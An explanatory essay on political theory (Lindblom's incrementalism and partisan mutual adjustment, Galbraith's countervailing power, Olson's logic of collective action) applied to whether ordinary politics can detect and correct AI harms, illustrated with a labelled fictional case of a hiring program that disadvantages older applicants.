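# Partisan mutual adjustment, the privileged position of business, and the correction of AI harms

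## Correcting policy by small steps, and what it depends on

Democracies seldom get a policy right at the first attempt. A legislature passes a law, learns what it did from complaints, court cases and statistics, and amends it some years later. Political scientists call this incrementalism. Its way of dealing with mistakes, incremental correction, is to improve policy through a series of small changes, each revised in light of its results. Artificial intelligence (AI) could harm a society suddenly, or slowly through small losses that add up over years. Would ordinary politics notice slow harm and fix it in time?

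In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) asked that question about an extreme case, in which people gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, and answered "Not necessarily". The same question applies to smaller cases, such as a computer program that keeps some people from getting job interviews.

### Lindblom and the method of small steps

Charles Lindblom (1917–2018) produced both the best-known defence of correcting policy by small steps and one of the leading criticisms of it. He took his doctorate in economics at Chicago, but according to *In Memoriam* (2018), the American Political Science Association's obituary, many at Yale found him too unorthodox for a career in its economics department, and he moved to political science. There he taught and wrote with Robert Dahl, whose main subject was pluralism, the view that many competing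 groups share power in a democracy and none of them dominates every issue. Most of these are interest groups, organisations such as trade unions, business associations and charities that try to influence policy on behalf of people with a common stake in it.

Lindblom brought an economist's liking for markets to this picture. Blokland's *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* reproduces an interview from 2000 in which Lindblom attributed this liking to the idea of getting something for nothing, because markets coordinate everyone's behaviour without anyone trying to. He thought a good deal of politics worked the same way.

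*The Science of "Muddling" Through* (Lindblom, 1959), his most famous article, begins with an official who has to make policy on inflation and can proceed in two ways. One is to list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, calculate how much of each is worth how much of the others, and then compare all possible policies, even the abolition of prices and markets. The other is to aim at keeping prices level, perhaps with a few other goals, and compare a handful of measures that differ a little from current policy. Lindblom argued that no one can follow the first method for complex problems, because officials lack the time, information and intellectual capacity it requires.

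Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, described the second way in detail. Officials look only at policies close to the existing one and analyse only how those policies differ. They treat each choice as one in a series, so that the next can make up for the last. They discover what they value partly by choosing, much as a car buyer may not realise that looks matter to them until they are standing in front of two cars. They also leave out consequences that they know to be important. Lindblom admitted that this looks shocking, but answered that other decision makers will take up what one neglects.

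Lindblom gave the example of a highway programme. The President and some advisers want it for defence, traffic and economic development, and they give no thought to its effect on churchgoing. Years later, churchmen see that too many people spend Sunday out driving, and they look for ways to fight this, perhaps without ever connecting it with the highways. He called this kind of coordination, with no one in charge of the whole, partisan mutual adjustment.

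*In Memoriam* points out that preferring small policy changes does not commit someone to a particular pace or direction of change, although critics often took Lindblom for a conservative. A government that tightened a rule every six months could make it much stricter over ten years.

The theory no longer has the following it once had. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, described the 1959 article as a spent intellectual force, though it had influenced earlier generations of scholars. Pal's verdict in *Assessing incrementalism* is more mixed. Pal finds that research since the 1950s has supported what Lindblom wrote about the limits of human reasoning, but has cast more doubt on his assumptions that governments can undo small decisions that turn out badly and that American politics can serve as the model for politics in general.

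### Five steps, and a case to follow through them

Whatever its standing as a theory, incrementalism makes one practical demand. News of a mistake has to get back to people who can do something about it. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, make this the centre of their account of how the United States regulates toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other risky technologies. (Both had worked for Lindblom at Yale, and they dedicated the book to him.) Uncertainty is usually so great at the outset, they write, that errors are inevitable, and governments improve by paying attention to errors once these become apparent. For a harm to end in a better rule, roughly the following has to happen:

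1. Someone notices the harm and has some idea of what is causing it.
2. Someone voices it, publicly or to an organisation that can speak up.
3. The complaint gets onto the agenda of a body with the power to act, such as a regulator or a legislature.
4. Those who want a change win a decision.
5. Someone checks what the decision achieved, and the body revises it if necessary.

If each step in this chain succeeded four times out of five, independently of the rest, only about one harm in three would make it through all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A defender of Lindblom would reply that a complaint that fails this year can come back next year, which is true if somebody is still there to bring it.

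Suppose that a software company sells a program for scoring job applications, and that several hundred employers use the scores to decide whom to interview. The company trained the program on the records of past employees whom managers had rated highly. Most of those people happened to be under 40 when they joined, so the program marks down applications that do not resemble theirs, because of a degree from the 1980s, say, or a first job at a firm that no longer exists. Qualified older applicants miss out on interviews as a result. Nobody at the company intended this. (The case is fictional, numbers included.)

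If correction works, it might go like this, without anyone having to work out a complete policy on AI in hiring. A union of office workers compares its members' experiences and finds that those over 50 rarely hear back from employers that use the program. It publishes the figures, a newspaper reports them, and the labour regulator demands to see the scores. The regulator confirms the gap and orders the company to test for age bias before each new release. A year later, the regulator measures the gap again, finds that it has halved, and makes the test stricter.

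Correction could also stall at the start, because nobody notices the harm. Suppose a 58-year-old bookkeeper applies to forty employers and all of them reject her. People fail to get interviews for many reasons, and rejections from forty different employers don't appear to have a single cause. She may not even know that a program read her applications. The employers know little more, since they receive a list of decent candidates and never meet the people missing from it. To find the pattern, someone has to compare thousands of applicants' scores with their ages, and the scores are held by the companies that sell or use the program.

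The harms of older technologies sometimes took decades to notice. Morone and Woodhouse report that persuasive evidence of harm from the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and that evidence on lead and asbestos took even longer. They add that American industry was using more than sixty thousand chemicals when they wrote, too many for anyone to watch closely, and that regulators lacked the information they needed to rank them by danger.

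Even if a statistician finds the pattern, someone still has to protest. The rejected applicants don't know one another, and each has lost only the chance of an interview, so they have more reason to apply for another job than to start a campaign. A recruiter who suspects the program may keep quiet to protect their own job. Lindblom's 1959 article, as Pal summarises it, assumed that every important value or interest has a watchdog. A charity for older people might well be the watchdog here, if it hears of the problem and has the staff to pursue it. Lindblom allowed that a neglected value may move no one to action until a decade later, when the bookkeeper will probably have retired.

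Even when people complain, officials may not act. The regulator may have a backlog, or may accept the company's assurance that its engineers are looking into the problem. The chair of a legislative committee may decide against a hearing because employers in the district would dislike it, even if none of them has called. These failures are hard to see from outside because no vote is taken and often nothing is written down.

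If there is a hearing, and then a bill to make age testing compulsory, opponents will speak out, and the delay will have strengthened their position. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, distinguishes two things a society needs to manage a technology: knowledge of the risk and enough control to act on it. These tend to arrive at different times, a difficulty the British historian David Collingridge described in what became known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people know too little about its effects to choose sensible rules. Once they know enough, companies and users depend on it and resist the rules. In the first year of the hiring program, a ban would have disrupted very little, but nobody had grounds for one. By the sixth year the evidence is strong, but several hundred employers have let most of their recruiters go.

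A legislature can also be bad at small amendments for reasons unrelated to the issue it is considering. Lewallen (2024), in *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking*, argues that changes in the US Congress in the 1990s disrupted many of the processes behind step-by-step lawmaking, brought more partisanship into the specialised circles that deal with each policy area, and made it easier for majority-party leaders to enact their own agenda.

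If the bill passes anyway, the company might delete graduation dates from the data and announce that it has solved the problem. It may have, but the program may still be picking up age from other clues, such as the length of a career. Unless someone counts interviews by age after the change, the legislature will go on believing that its law worked. *"Muddling Through"?*, a set of teaching notes on Lindblom's article from the University of Utah, recommends writing measures of success and fixed review points into a policy from the start. Even a good review cannot undo all harm. Polluted groundwater, one of the examples in Morone and Woodhouse, can take centuries to recover. The harm in the hiring case is milder, but correcting the program would not restore the six years the bookkeeper lost.

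Failure is still not the normal outcome. Morone and Woodhouse began their research on the common assumption that the United States had botched the regulation of risky technologies, and were surprised by how intelligent the process was. As of 1988, none of the catastrophes predicted for the country had happened. Besides learning by trial and error, regulators had tested for dangers in advance and built in protections to limit the damage from mistakes. *Social Control of Technological Risks* likewise credits the industrial democracies with remarkable success since the 1970s. Its typical case is the car, which countries did clean up, though they started only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. On this account, catching up late counts as success only if the damage builds gradually and can be reversed.

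The same article sorts risks by how well societies have handled them. The easier ones include those whose causes people already understand, even if the technology is new, as when a new engine emits familiar gases. The harder ones include risks that depend on how people and institutions respond to an invention, and those that come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. The hiring program has features of both. Age discrimination is a familiar wrong, and many countries have laws against it, but the amount of harm the program does depends on how much employers come to trust its scores.

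### Why AI raises the question

Lindblom came to doubt an assumption behind his method. In the 1960s, by Blokland's account, he shared the pluralists' expectation that whenever one group grew too strong, another would form to restore the balance. He abandoned that expectation in *Politics and Markets* (1977), arguing that business holds a privileged position because governments depend on it for jobs and growth. He still favoured small steps. In the interview from 2000, he said that he had moved to the left and was torn between radicalism and caution, and that he now saw more openings for prudent, incremental changes that could be tested. In *The Limits of Policy Change*, a later defence of incrementalism, Hayes also calls for a more balanced struggle among social interests to improve the method.

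Two kinds of company largely determine how balanced the struggle over AI is. A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, builds the most capable general AI models. An AI-dependent firm is in another line of business, but its costs, products or share price rely on AI. The maker of the hiring program would be an AI-dependent firm if it built its product on a frontier developer's model, and so would an employer that could no longer sort its applications without the program.

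Few companies develop frontier models, because training and running them costs an enormous amount. A fault in one model can therefore appear in many products at once, and the people best able to explain it may all work for the same developer. But a regulator also has only a few companies to question, and as rivals they have reasons to point out each other's failings.

A government that is counting on new data centres for growth may also hesitate to pass a rule that investors would dislike. In Lindblom's later view, it would hesitate even if no one lobbied it. How much it hesitates should depend on how easily the investment could go elsewhere and how much voters care about the harm the rule addresses.

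The AI-dependent firms are the group whose side is hardest to predict. A pluralist would expect a powerful company's customers to be among the first to object when its product goes wrong, and the employers who bought the hiring program have lawyers and trade associations, which the bookkeeper does not. If these employers have already let their recruiters go, they may well side with the software company against an age-testing rule. Once rejected applicants start suing them, some of them may strongly support the rule.

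## 1953–1965: The case that competing interests correct each other's errors

Lindblom developed his argument for leaving correction to rival interests over about twelve years, starting with a book he wrote with Dahl, *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953). They refused to choose between capitalism and socialism because, they argued, every modern state mixes the same few techniques. *Kako shvatiti inkrementalizam?* (Petković, 2007), a Croatian study of Lindblom's work, distinguishes the four main techniques by who controls whom. In a hierarchy, leaders control the people below them. In a polyarchy, Dahl and Lindblom's word for democracy as it actually exists, citizens control leaders. In a price system, control runs both ways, and in bargaining, leaders control one another.

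Bargaining interested Lindblom most. In 1955 he wrote a memorandum about it for RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, and in the title he compared it to a hidden hand. *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965) is the fullest version of the comparison. In its preface he described himself as an economist who had applied the way buyers and sellers adjust to each other to politics. He thought that officials and lobbyists who each care about one part of a problem might together produce a policy that serves most people.

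### Why nobody can analyse the whole problem

The argument starts from how little one person or committee can take in. Lindblom's 1961 paper on taxing and spending used the federal budget as its test case. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages, and the hearings on it to many thousands more. A rational budget-maker would have to read all of this and also know how each programme affects the others and what citizens want. Even if a budget had just twenty programmes, and Congress could only cut, keep or raise each one, there would be about 3.5 billion possible budgets (3²⁰).

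Lindblom thought that dividing the work raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Someone still has to fit the parts together, and the best way to divide the work changes as conditions change. Subordinates mislead their superiors, often on purpose, and every subcommittee develops its own goals. He quoted Charles Hitch of RAND, who thought that a simple model could capture most of what matters about traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but only an almost trivial share of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision.

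The other obstacle is that people disagree about what a policy is for, which better calculation would not change. Elections seldom settle the disagreement, because a winning candidate may have held the less popular view on foreign policy, and most budget choices never come up in a campaign. People even disagree about which things are ends and which are means. One legislator may want lower taxes for their own sake, while another sees them as a way to full employment. In *Incrementalism*, Bendor concludes that this part of Lindblom's work, the case against complete analysis, has held up well.

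### Disjointed incrementalism

Lindblom and the philosopher David Braybrooke gave the alternative its formal name, disjointed incrementalism, in *A Strategy of Decision* (1963). According to Petković, Lindblom chose "disjointed" knowing that it sounds like a fault. Analysis is disjointed because many agencies and groups each study their own part of a problem, without a common plan. Policy is also remedial, moving away from present ills rather than toward an ideal. Lindblom and Braybrooke expected this arrangement to give better results than a tidy, centralised one.

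People often find it easier to agree on what is wrong than on an ideal. Those who disagree about the just distribution of income may still agree that a particular benefit is too low. Lindblom's own example was a sales tax, which several legislators can support for different reasons without having to compare them.

Small steps also suit trial and error. If a new measure closely resembles an old one, officials can roughly predict its effects, so they are more likely to notice unexpected results and can address them in the next measure. Computer scientists use a similar procedure called local search, in which a program repeatedly moves to a slightly better neighbouring solution. Bendor counts it among the parts of Lindblom's method that now flourish elsewhere. However, the program may stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours even though a much better one exists further away.

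Abram Bergson, a Harvard economist whose reply appeared with Lindblom's 1961 paper, doubted that small steps save as much thought as Lindblom believed. Even a modest government measure changes how much of many goods people produce and buy. Bergson argued that to judge the measure, an official needs some view of what those goods are worth and who should get them, and that forming this view means accepting most of the theory that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. He also wondered whether officials who leave out an important consequence, trusting that somebody else will weigh it, "might not often be disappointed".

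### How partisans adjust to one another

Lindblom trusted that, through partisan mutual adjustment, somebody else would weigh what one decision-maker left out. By a partisan he meant anyone in the policy process who pursues their own aims, such as a trade union, a ministry or a member of Congress. Partisans need not be aggressive or narrow-minded. He distinguished mutual adjustment from decentralisation, which still implies a centre, according to *Resisting Comprehensive Action*, Education Evolving's account of a talk he gave.

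The 1965 book lists twelve ways in which partisans adjust. Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, examined which of them would make people better off. In three, the adaptive forms, a decision maker changes their own plans without trying to change anyone else's. In the other nine, the manipulated forms, the decision maker tries to get others to act differently.

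Parametric adjustment is the simplest adaptive form. The decision maker takes others' decisions as given and does the best they can. Scharpf and Mohr give the example of committees that set technical standards for international telecommunications. Where their fields overlapped, the committee that was furthest ahead set its own standard and the others worked around it, rather than fighting over whose standard should prevail or setting up a joint committee to decide.

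In deferential adjustment, a decision maker takes care to do the other party no more than trivial harm. Scharpf saw something close to this in a study of the German federal government in the 1970s. The Cabinet was generally unwilling to act while ministries were in dispute, so a ministry with a new proposal had to design it to avoid objections from any other ministry. Calculated adjustment lies between deferring and ignoring. The decision maker estimates the harm to others and avoids some of it. Highway planners might move a route to spare a school but refuse to move it again to protect the profits of an old toll road.

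Bargaining, one of the manipulated forms, is an exchange of threats or promises. Lindblom's example was the Pick-Sloan plan for the Missouri River. The Army Engineers had a scheme for flood control and navigation, the Bureau of Reclamation had a rival one for irrigation and power, and the two federal agencies settled by accepting most of each other's projects. The reservoirs later flooded land on several Indian reservations, whose people had taken no part in the bargain.

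Persuasion, which Lindblom called partisan discussion, appeals to the other side's values. A senator who wants a tax cut can't expect a high-spending colleague to share his dislike of big government, so he looks for facts that would make a cut attractive to someone who likes spending. Compensation is payment for harm, as when the backers of a highway offer the owners of a toll road money for the traffic they will lose. Reciprocity is the exchange of favours. A senator might vote for a highway that misses his state and expect help with a harbour next year. A group that has no hold over its opponent can also work through someone who does, for instance by getting the President to dismiss an obstructive agency head.

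Scharpf and Mohr found that these methods, used one at a time, seldom deliver what Lindblom hoped for. Parametric adjustment can cycle without settling or leave everybody worse off. Competing unions, for example, may each raise their wage demands in response to the others until inflation cancels the gains. Deferential adjustment prevents such losses but also blocks most changes. Suppose that each party other than the proposer has an even chance of objecting, independently of the rest. With n parties in all, the chance that nobody objects is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is a half for two parties and one in 512 for ten. Bargaining can rescue some of the blocked proposals by compensating the losers, but talks become slower and costlier with every party that joins, and each has a reason to exaggerate what it stands to lose.

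Lindblom had pointed out that real politics mixes these methods, so Scharpf and Mohr simulated mixtures on a computer. In one that did well, small groups worked out joint solutions among themselves and then had to get everyone else's agreement, either by avoiding harm to them or by compensating them. This brought relatively high gains with a moderate amount of negotiation, and Scharpf and Mohr thought the pattern quite common in real governments. The result partly vindicates Lindblom, but only for interests that somebody represents. Scharpf and Mohr argued that negotiators find it so hard to agree among themselves that they are even more likely than a single decision maker to ignore the effects on people outside the negotiation.

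### Watchdogs and partisan analysis

Lindblom expected people excluded from one decision-making body to have a protector in another. In a passage of his 1959 article, reprinted in the blog post *Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012), he wrote that almost every interest in the United States has its watchdog, because people are free to organise and government agencies are sensitive to pressure from organised groups. A watchdog can repair damage that others have done, or anticipate and prevent it. His example was the distribution of income, on which no part of the American government had an overall policy. Farm groups, unions, school boards, tax authorities and housing agencies each pressed for their own concerns, and a problem that one of them neglected became central for another. Small policy steps also help, because a group can more easily predict what its rivals will do next when they make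 only small changes.

This claim is about knowledge. A school board knows about its schools and a farm group knows about crop prices, and a policy can reflect both without anyone having to understand both. Partisans also produce new knowledge, because they have to give potential allies reasons to support them. Lindblom later called this partisan analysis. In the hiring case, the union probably won't persuade a pro-business legislator by describing its members' hardship. It may do better with a study of the good candidates whom employers never saw. The software company will then pay for its own study, and each side will look for errors in the other's.

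Gerhard Colm, an economist at the National Planning Association, made a related point in another comment on the 1961 paper. Nobody wins support for a bigger defence budget by saying it would be good for their own defence business, so groups have to argue from the general interest. Colm meant this as a criticism of Lindblom, who he thought had left out the general interest. But his point also gives a reason to expect partisans' arguments to contain something useful to people who don't share their aims.

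A much older argument for dividing power is that it prevents tyranny. Dahl argued in his 1967 textbook on American democracy, as *Neo-Pluralism* summarises it, that having many centres of power tames power, keeps coercion to a minimum, wins the consent of all citizens in the long run, and settles conflicts peacefully. Lindblom noted in a 1961 footnote that political scientists asked whether such a system guards against too much power in one place, whereas he asked whether it helps people choose rationally. A constitution may do well on one count and badly on the other. A veto that stops a tyrant can also block the correction of a mistake, and a country without tyranny may still have no one who knows that a program is turning away older applicants.

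### What the watchdog claim assumes

Rival interests can correct each other's errors only if every important interest has a watchdog, and the watchdogs have information and access to people who can act. No participant can have a veto over everything, and steps that turn out badly must be reversible. Lindblom saw at least some of the difficulties.

Lindblom never claimed that every watchdog was strong enough, and he didn't think everyone had to take part. He argued in the 1961 paper that it would be enough if the active minority held roughly the same mix of values, with the same intensity, as all the citizens who cared about the issue. That condition is demanding, and Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that the most widely shared interests are the hardest to organise gives a reason to doubt that it usually holds. Colm raised a case in which it cannot hold when he asked how people not yet born, who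 have a stake in many programmes, could express a preference.

The churchmen in Lindblom's highway example need less information than people in many real cases, because they can work on attendance without knowing what reduced it. A charity that sees older people out of work, but does not know about the hiring program, might offer courses in interview technique, which won't help applicants who never get an interview.

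Lindblom was surprisingly relaxed about vetoes in 1961. He argued that a democracy wins each group's consent by conceding whatever the group demands in return, so long as not too many groups demand too much. He valued this feature even though it sometimes turned into blackmail, "as perhaps it has been in the fight against desegregation". The example counts heavily against him, since the concession harmed Black Americans, and many of those in the South could not vote. By 1979, as Petković notes, he was complaining that the veto powers in American government made even small corrections too rare.

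In the 1959 article, Lindblom conceded that one agency might destroy something of value before another could act to protect it. He answered that any form of organisation runs this risk. That is true, but the risk is more serious for a method that relies on fixing mistakes afterwards than for one that looks hard for them beforehand. Small steps can also become hard to reverse even when they destroy nothing. Scharpf and Mohr cite the QWERTY keyboard, which stayed in use because people had already adapted to it, even if a better layout was possible.

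### Too timid?

The best-known objections to muddling through in the 1960s were that it was too cautious. In 1964 Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, argued that the method makes sense only when present policies are broadly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them are changing much. If a country's policy is bad, or the problem is new, small changes to current practice are unlikely to provide an answer. Dror also feared that officials would use the theory to justify inertia.

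The sociologist Amitai Etzioni added in 1967 that small decisions often follow from an earlier large one, such as the decision to enter a war. Lindblom's method does little to explain or improve these large decisions. He proposed a compromise called mixed scanning, in which decision makers survey the whole field roughly, study a few parts closely, and shift their effort between the two as the situation changes.

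Lindblom replied that change by small steps need not be slow. If a government lowers a pollution limit by a tenth every year, after ten years the limit is about 35 per cent of its original level (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), which is lower than a single cut by half would have left it.

That answers the charge that small steps must be conservative, but quick steps still depend on good evidence. A regulator can revise a rule every year, yet if proof of harm takes twenty-five years to build up, as it did with DDT, most of the revisions will be guesses. Many governments don't take the steps at all, and *Lindblom's lament* points out that Lindblom spent very little time on the possibility that policy stays as it is. Large changes are also less rare than he thought. *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making* reports later research suggesting that they can follow a crisis or an outburst of public feeling, so an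 error that small steps have missed for years may still get a sudden and drastic correction.

Etzioni also objected that adjustment among partisans favours those who are already strong, because the poor and the unorganised have so little to bargain with. Faster steps do not answer this objection, because if he was right, they would only bring the strong what they want sooner.

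## 1952–1965: Whether the people who are harmed will organise

Etzioni's objection would matter less if weak groups grew stronger over time. Lindblom's watchdogs are mostly organised groups, and while he was developing his argument, two economists reached opposite conclusions about how readily such groups form. John Kenneth Galbraith of Harvard argued in *American Capitalism* (1952) that powerful companies cause opponents to organise against them. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large numbers of people with a common interest usually do nothing about it.

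### Galbraith: power on the other side of the market

Economists had long counted on competition to protect customers and workers. A textile mill that overcharged its customers or underpaid its workers would lose them to another mill. By the 1950s, however, three or four companies dominated many American industries, and they tacitly agreed not to compete on price. In the book's central chapter, reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (Galbraith, 2001), Galbraith argued that this had not left Americans much worse off, because customers, suppliers and workers had built up power of their own, which he called countervailing power.

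People who deal with a monopolist have two incentives to organise. They need to defend themselves, and if they organise successfully they can also take a share of its profits. Galbraith's clearest case was steel. In the early 1920s steelworkers still worked a seventy-two-hour week, with a twenty-four-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed. Galbraith argued that workers organised because the companies had used their power so harshly, and that this power did more to create the steelworkers' union than the union's leaders did. Strong unions had generally developed where corporations were strong, as in cars, rubber and electrical goods. Farm labourers had hardly any unions, because the typical farmer had little power over them and no monopoly profits to share, but in California, where farms were large, labourers kept trying to organise.

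His other main example was the retail chain. A grocery chain the size of A&P could bargain with a soap manufacturer in a way that a single shopper can't. The chain could threaten to make its own soap, offer one manufacturer all its business for a lower price, or leave the manufacturer unsure of its next order. *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power* (Vance, 1954), a hostile Marxist review that quotes Galbraith at length, reports that he also admired the way Sears bought tyres at 29 to 40 per cent below the market price. Consumer co-operatives did the same job in Scandinavia, and he thought the United States had few of them only because the chains had started doing it first.

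Galbraith knew that the process could fail. House builders were too small to bargain with the companies that sold them materials. During inflation, a seller with plenty of customers does not have to give way to any of them, and a union and an employer can agree on a wage rise and add it to the price. Farmers had tried for decades to build selling co-operatives, but a co-operative could not control how much its members grew, and a farmer who stayed outside did better than those who joined. Farmers eventually turned to the government, and Galbraith approved. *John Kenneth Galbraith*, a review of his book by Meissner (1953), noted that he made it a prime duty of government to strengthen groups too weak to protect themselves. Meissner worried that powerful groups often try to take over the government and suppress their opponents. A group that needs the state's help may then have to win it from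 officials who already listen to the other side.

The American Economic Association held a session on Galbraith's book in December 1953. The most damaging criticism came from George Stigler, who asked why two powerful sides should eliminate monopoly profits when they could share them. Suppose a bar of soap costs 60 cents to make and the manufacturer sells it to shops for a dollar. A big chain negotiates the price down to 80 cents. If the chain keeps its shelf price the same, it takes 20 cents of the manufacturer's 40-cent profit and shoppers gain nothing.

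Galbraith conceded to the session that his critics were probably right that shoppers benefited because retailers still competed with one another. He also changed the standard for judging countervailing power, arguing that it had eased social conflict and that peace in the coalfields was well worth higher coal prices. That defence works for miners but does little for anyone outside the bargain.

Later research on prices has mostly supported Stigler. Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, describes several models in which stronger buyers can make consumers pay more. He also cites studies of medicines and hospital services in which large buyers got discounts only where suppliers competed. Alexander (2020), in *Countervailing Power*, a paper for an American group that campaigns for stricter competition law, cites evidence that insurers in concentrated markets paid hospitals less while patients'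 premiums went up. Shoppers can still gain in some markets. Noll (2004), in *"Buyer Power" and Economic Policy*, considers branded goods, whose prices have to cover the cost of development and advertising. A retail chain can push those prices down towards the cost of production and pass on some of the saving, but some makers will eventually close, leaving shoppers with less choice.

In the hiring case, the software company's customers are the employers, not the applicants. If employers band together, they may well get a 20% discount, but the program will go on scoring older applicants lower. An employer has a reason to complain about age bias only if it realises that it is losing good candidates or fears that one of them will sue.

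### Olson: why large groups stay unorganised

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that Galbraith's theory of countervailing power, like several others, assumed what it needed to prove, namely that people who share an interest will act on it. He made the same criticism of the pluralists, comparing them to the anarchists who had expected people to co-operate spontaneously once the state was gone.

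Olson's argument starts from the benefits that organised groups seek. A tariff on imported wheat raises the price for every wheat farmer in the country, including those who never paid the farm lobby. Economists call this a collective good, a benefit that no one can practicably withhold from group members who didn't pay for it. Each farmer would therefore like to have the tariff and let the others pay for it. A farmer can't expect to set an example by paying, because in a group of a million nobody notices whether one member contributes. Olson pointed out that no major modern state has managed to support itself on voluntary donations, even though patriotism is about as strong as any feeling in politics.

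In the simplest version of his theory, a member will pay for a collective good alone if their own share of the benefit is greater than the whole cost. Most political campaigns offer only a chance of success, and a contribution changes that chance a little. A self-interested member then contributes only if

Δp × b > c

where b is the member's own share of the benefit, Δp is the amount by which the contribution changes the chance of success, and c is what it costs.

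Suppose ten companies now sell hiring programs with the same fault. Two million older applicants lose an average of $300 each, or $600 million in total. Each company makes an extra $30 million by not testing its program for age bias, or $300 million in total. These figures are invented too. A rule requiring the companies to test for age bias would save the applicants twice what it cost the companies.

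An applicant is considering giving $50 to a campaign for the rule. Her gift would raise the chance of success by one in ten million, which is worth 0.0000001 × $300, or $0.00003, to her. It would have to raise the chance by one in six to be worth $50, so she keeps her money. One of the companies is considering spending $1 million on lobbying against the rule. That would raise the chance of blocking it by ten percentage points, which is worth 0.1 × $30 million, or $3 million, to the company, so it spends the money.

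These numbers make a dollar from the company fifty times as effective as a dollar from the applicant, which is perhaps fair if the company already employs lobbyists. But the result would be the same if their dollars were equally effective, because her $50 would still be worth only $0.0015 to her. She doesn't give because nearly all the benefit would go to other people. For the two million applicants together, her gift is worth 0.0000001 × $600 million, or $60, so they would all be better off if everyone gave.

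The companies have a milder version of the same problem. If one of them spends the million dollars, the other nine together gain $27 million without spending anything. Olson found that in small groups the member with the most at stake often pays for the rest. In the National Association of Manufacturers, an American business lobby, about 5 per cent of the members contributed about half the money. Small groups can also bargain over who pays, because each member can see what the others are doing. Many industries were small enough for this. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than twenty members.

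Olson thought this explained why business had so many lobbies. An index that Congress compiled in the late 1940s listed 1,247 lobbying organisations, excluding Indian tribes, and 825 of them represented business. He thought an industry of ten firms might get a tax exemption that nobody else was watching, but business as a whole had the same trouble organising as other large groups, and it had failed to stop progressive taxation or the growth of social welfare. If he was right, AI developers should find it easier to weaken a technical clause in a bill than to win an argument that the whole country is following.

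### How some large groups manage it

Unions, farmers and doctors had all organised in large numbers by 1965. Olson argued that their members had joined for reasons other than lobbying. An organisation can use what he called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. The American Medical Association helped its members defend themselves against malpractice suits and sent them a medical journal. Many unions had agreements that made membership a condition of the job. Once such incentives have brought in members and dues, an organisation can afford to lobby, and its political influence is a by-product of its other work.

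In the hiring case, the office workers' union can pay for a statistician because its members joined for help with wages and dismissals. But most of those members have jobs. In *collective action* (2008), an entry for a dictionary of economics, Olson observed that the unemployed are not organised in any country. They have no workplace to picket and can't make membership a condition of employment. The rejected applicants are in much the same position, and most don't know they belong to a group. Olson also expected selective incentives to favour people who were already well placed. Doctors and lawyers usually organised before skilled workers, and skilled workers before the unskilled.

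If Olson is right, people with a large personal stake will be overrepresented among those who take part in politics, and people who each lose a little will be underrepresented. That would cast doubt on Lindblom's hope that the active minority would be representative.

Yet large groups without obvious selective incentives do sometimes get what they want, as the public-interest groups of the 1960s and 1970s showed. One reason is that someone else may profit from organising them. The economist Richard Wagner, reviewing Olson's book in 1966, argued that politicians seeking votes will take up the cause of people who have no lobby. A lawyer may take it up for a fee. If the law allows a single suit on behalf of all two million applicants, and the lawyer's share is a quarter, recovering the full $600 million would earn the lawyer $150 million. With a one-in-ten chance of winning that sum, the lawyer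 could justify spending up to $15 million on the case. The applicants would not have to organise, but the lawyer would still need the scores to prove the case.

Foundations and rich donors can also pay most of the cost of a campaign. The political scientist Jack Walker surveyed American interest groups in the early 1980s and found that most citizens' groups had started with such outside money. This avoids Olson's problem, but the choice of causes then depends on what donors have heard of and care about. For example, age bias in hiring software might interest a foundation once a newspaper has written about it.

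Some people give because they think it right. Olson accepted this, but thought his theory was of little use for explaining charities, since counting the warm feeling of giving as a private reward would make the theory impossible to refute. In the example above, a gift of $50 brings the applicants as a whole $60, so it is worth making for anyone who values a stranger's dollar at least five-sixths as much as their own. Few people are that generous to strangers in general, but a campaign doesn't need two million of them.

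Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009, also challenged the prediction. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) described herders, fishers and farmers who had looked after shared pastures, fishing grounds and irrigation canals for generations, without a government to force them and without dividing the resource into private property. In the Swiss village of Törbel, nobody was allowed to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Such arrangements lasted where it was clear who belonged, the users made the rules and watched one another, and a first offence brought only a small penalty. Her findings are strong evidence against the idea that self-interest always defeats co-operation. They are less encouraging for the applicants, who are strangers scattered across a country and cannot see who is doing their part.

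Olson wrote when organising meant paying for postage, telephone calls and hired halls. He allowed that some political acts, such as voting or signing a petition, take so little effort that people don't stop to weigh them up. The internet has added many more. Arthur Lupia and Gisela Sin argued in 2003 that cheap communication reduces the disadvantage of large groups, because organisers can find members easily and let everyone see who has contributed. An online form that asked 5,000 applicants for their age, their qualifications and the replies they had received might reveal the same pattern as the union's survey, at very little cost. But somebody would first have to suspect the program, and officials may give less weight to a complaint that took ten seconds to send.

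### Which harms from AI bring people together

Both theories concern people who know what is happening to them. With AI, it also matters whether the victims can tell that a program caused their loss. Complaints are most likely when a few people suffer a large loss and know the cause, and least likely when many people each suffer a small loss and don't know the cause.

| Harm | Who bears it | Can they trace it? |
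|---|---|---|
| A scoring program marks down some applicants | Many people, who lose a chance each | Rarely, without the scores |
| Pricing software adds a little to rents or fares | Many people, who lose a few dollars each | Rarely, without the sellers' data |
| Employers stop advertising junior jobs | Many people starting their careers | Hardly at all, since nobody is dismissed |
| Data centres push up electricity bills | Many households | Partly, since the bill is visible but its causes are mixed |
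| A company replaces a call centre with a chatbot | A few hundred workers in one place | Usually |
| A developer trains a model on a publisher's archive | A few large companies and many individual writers | Often, though it may take a lawsuit |
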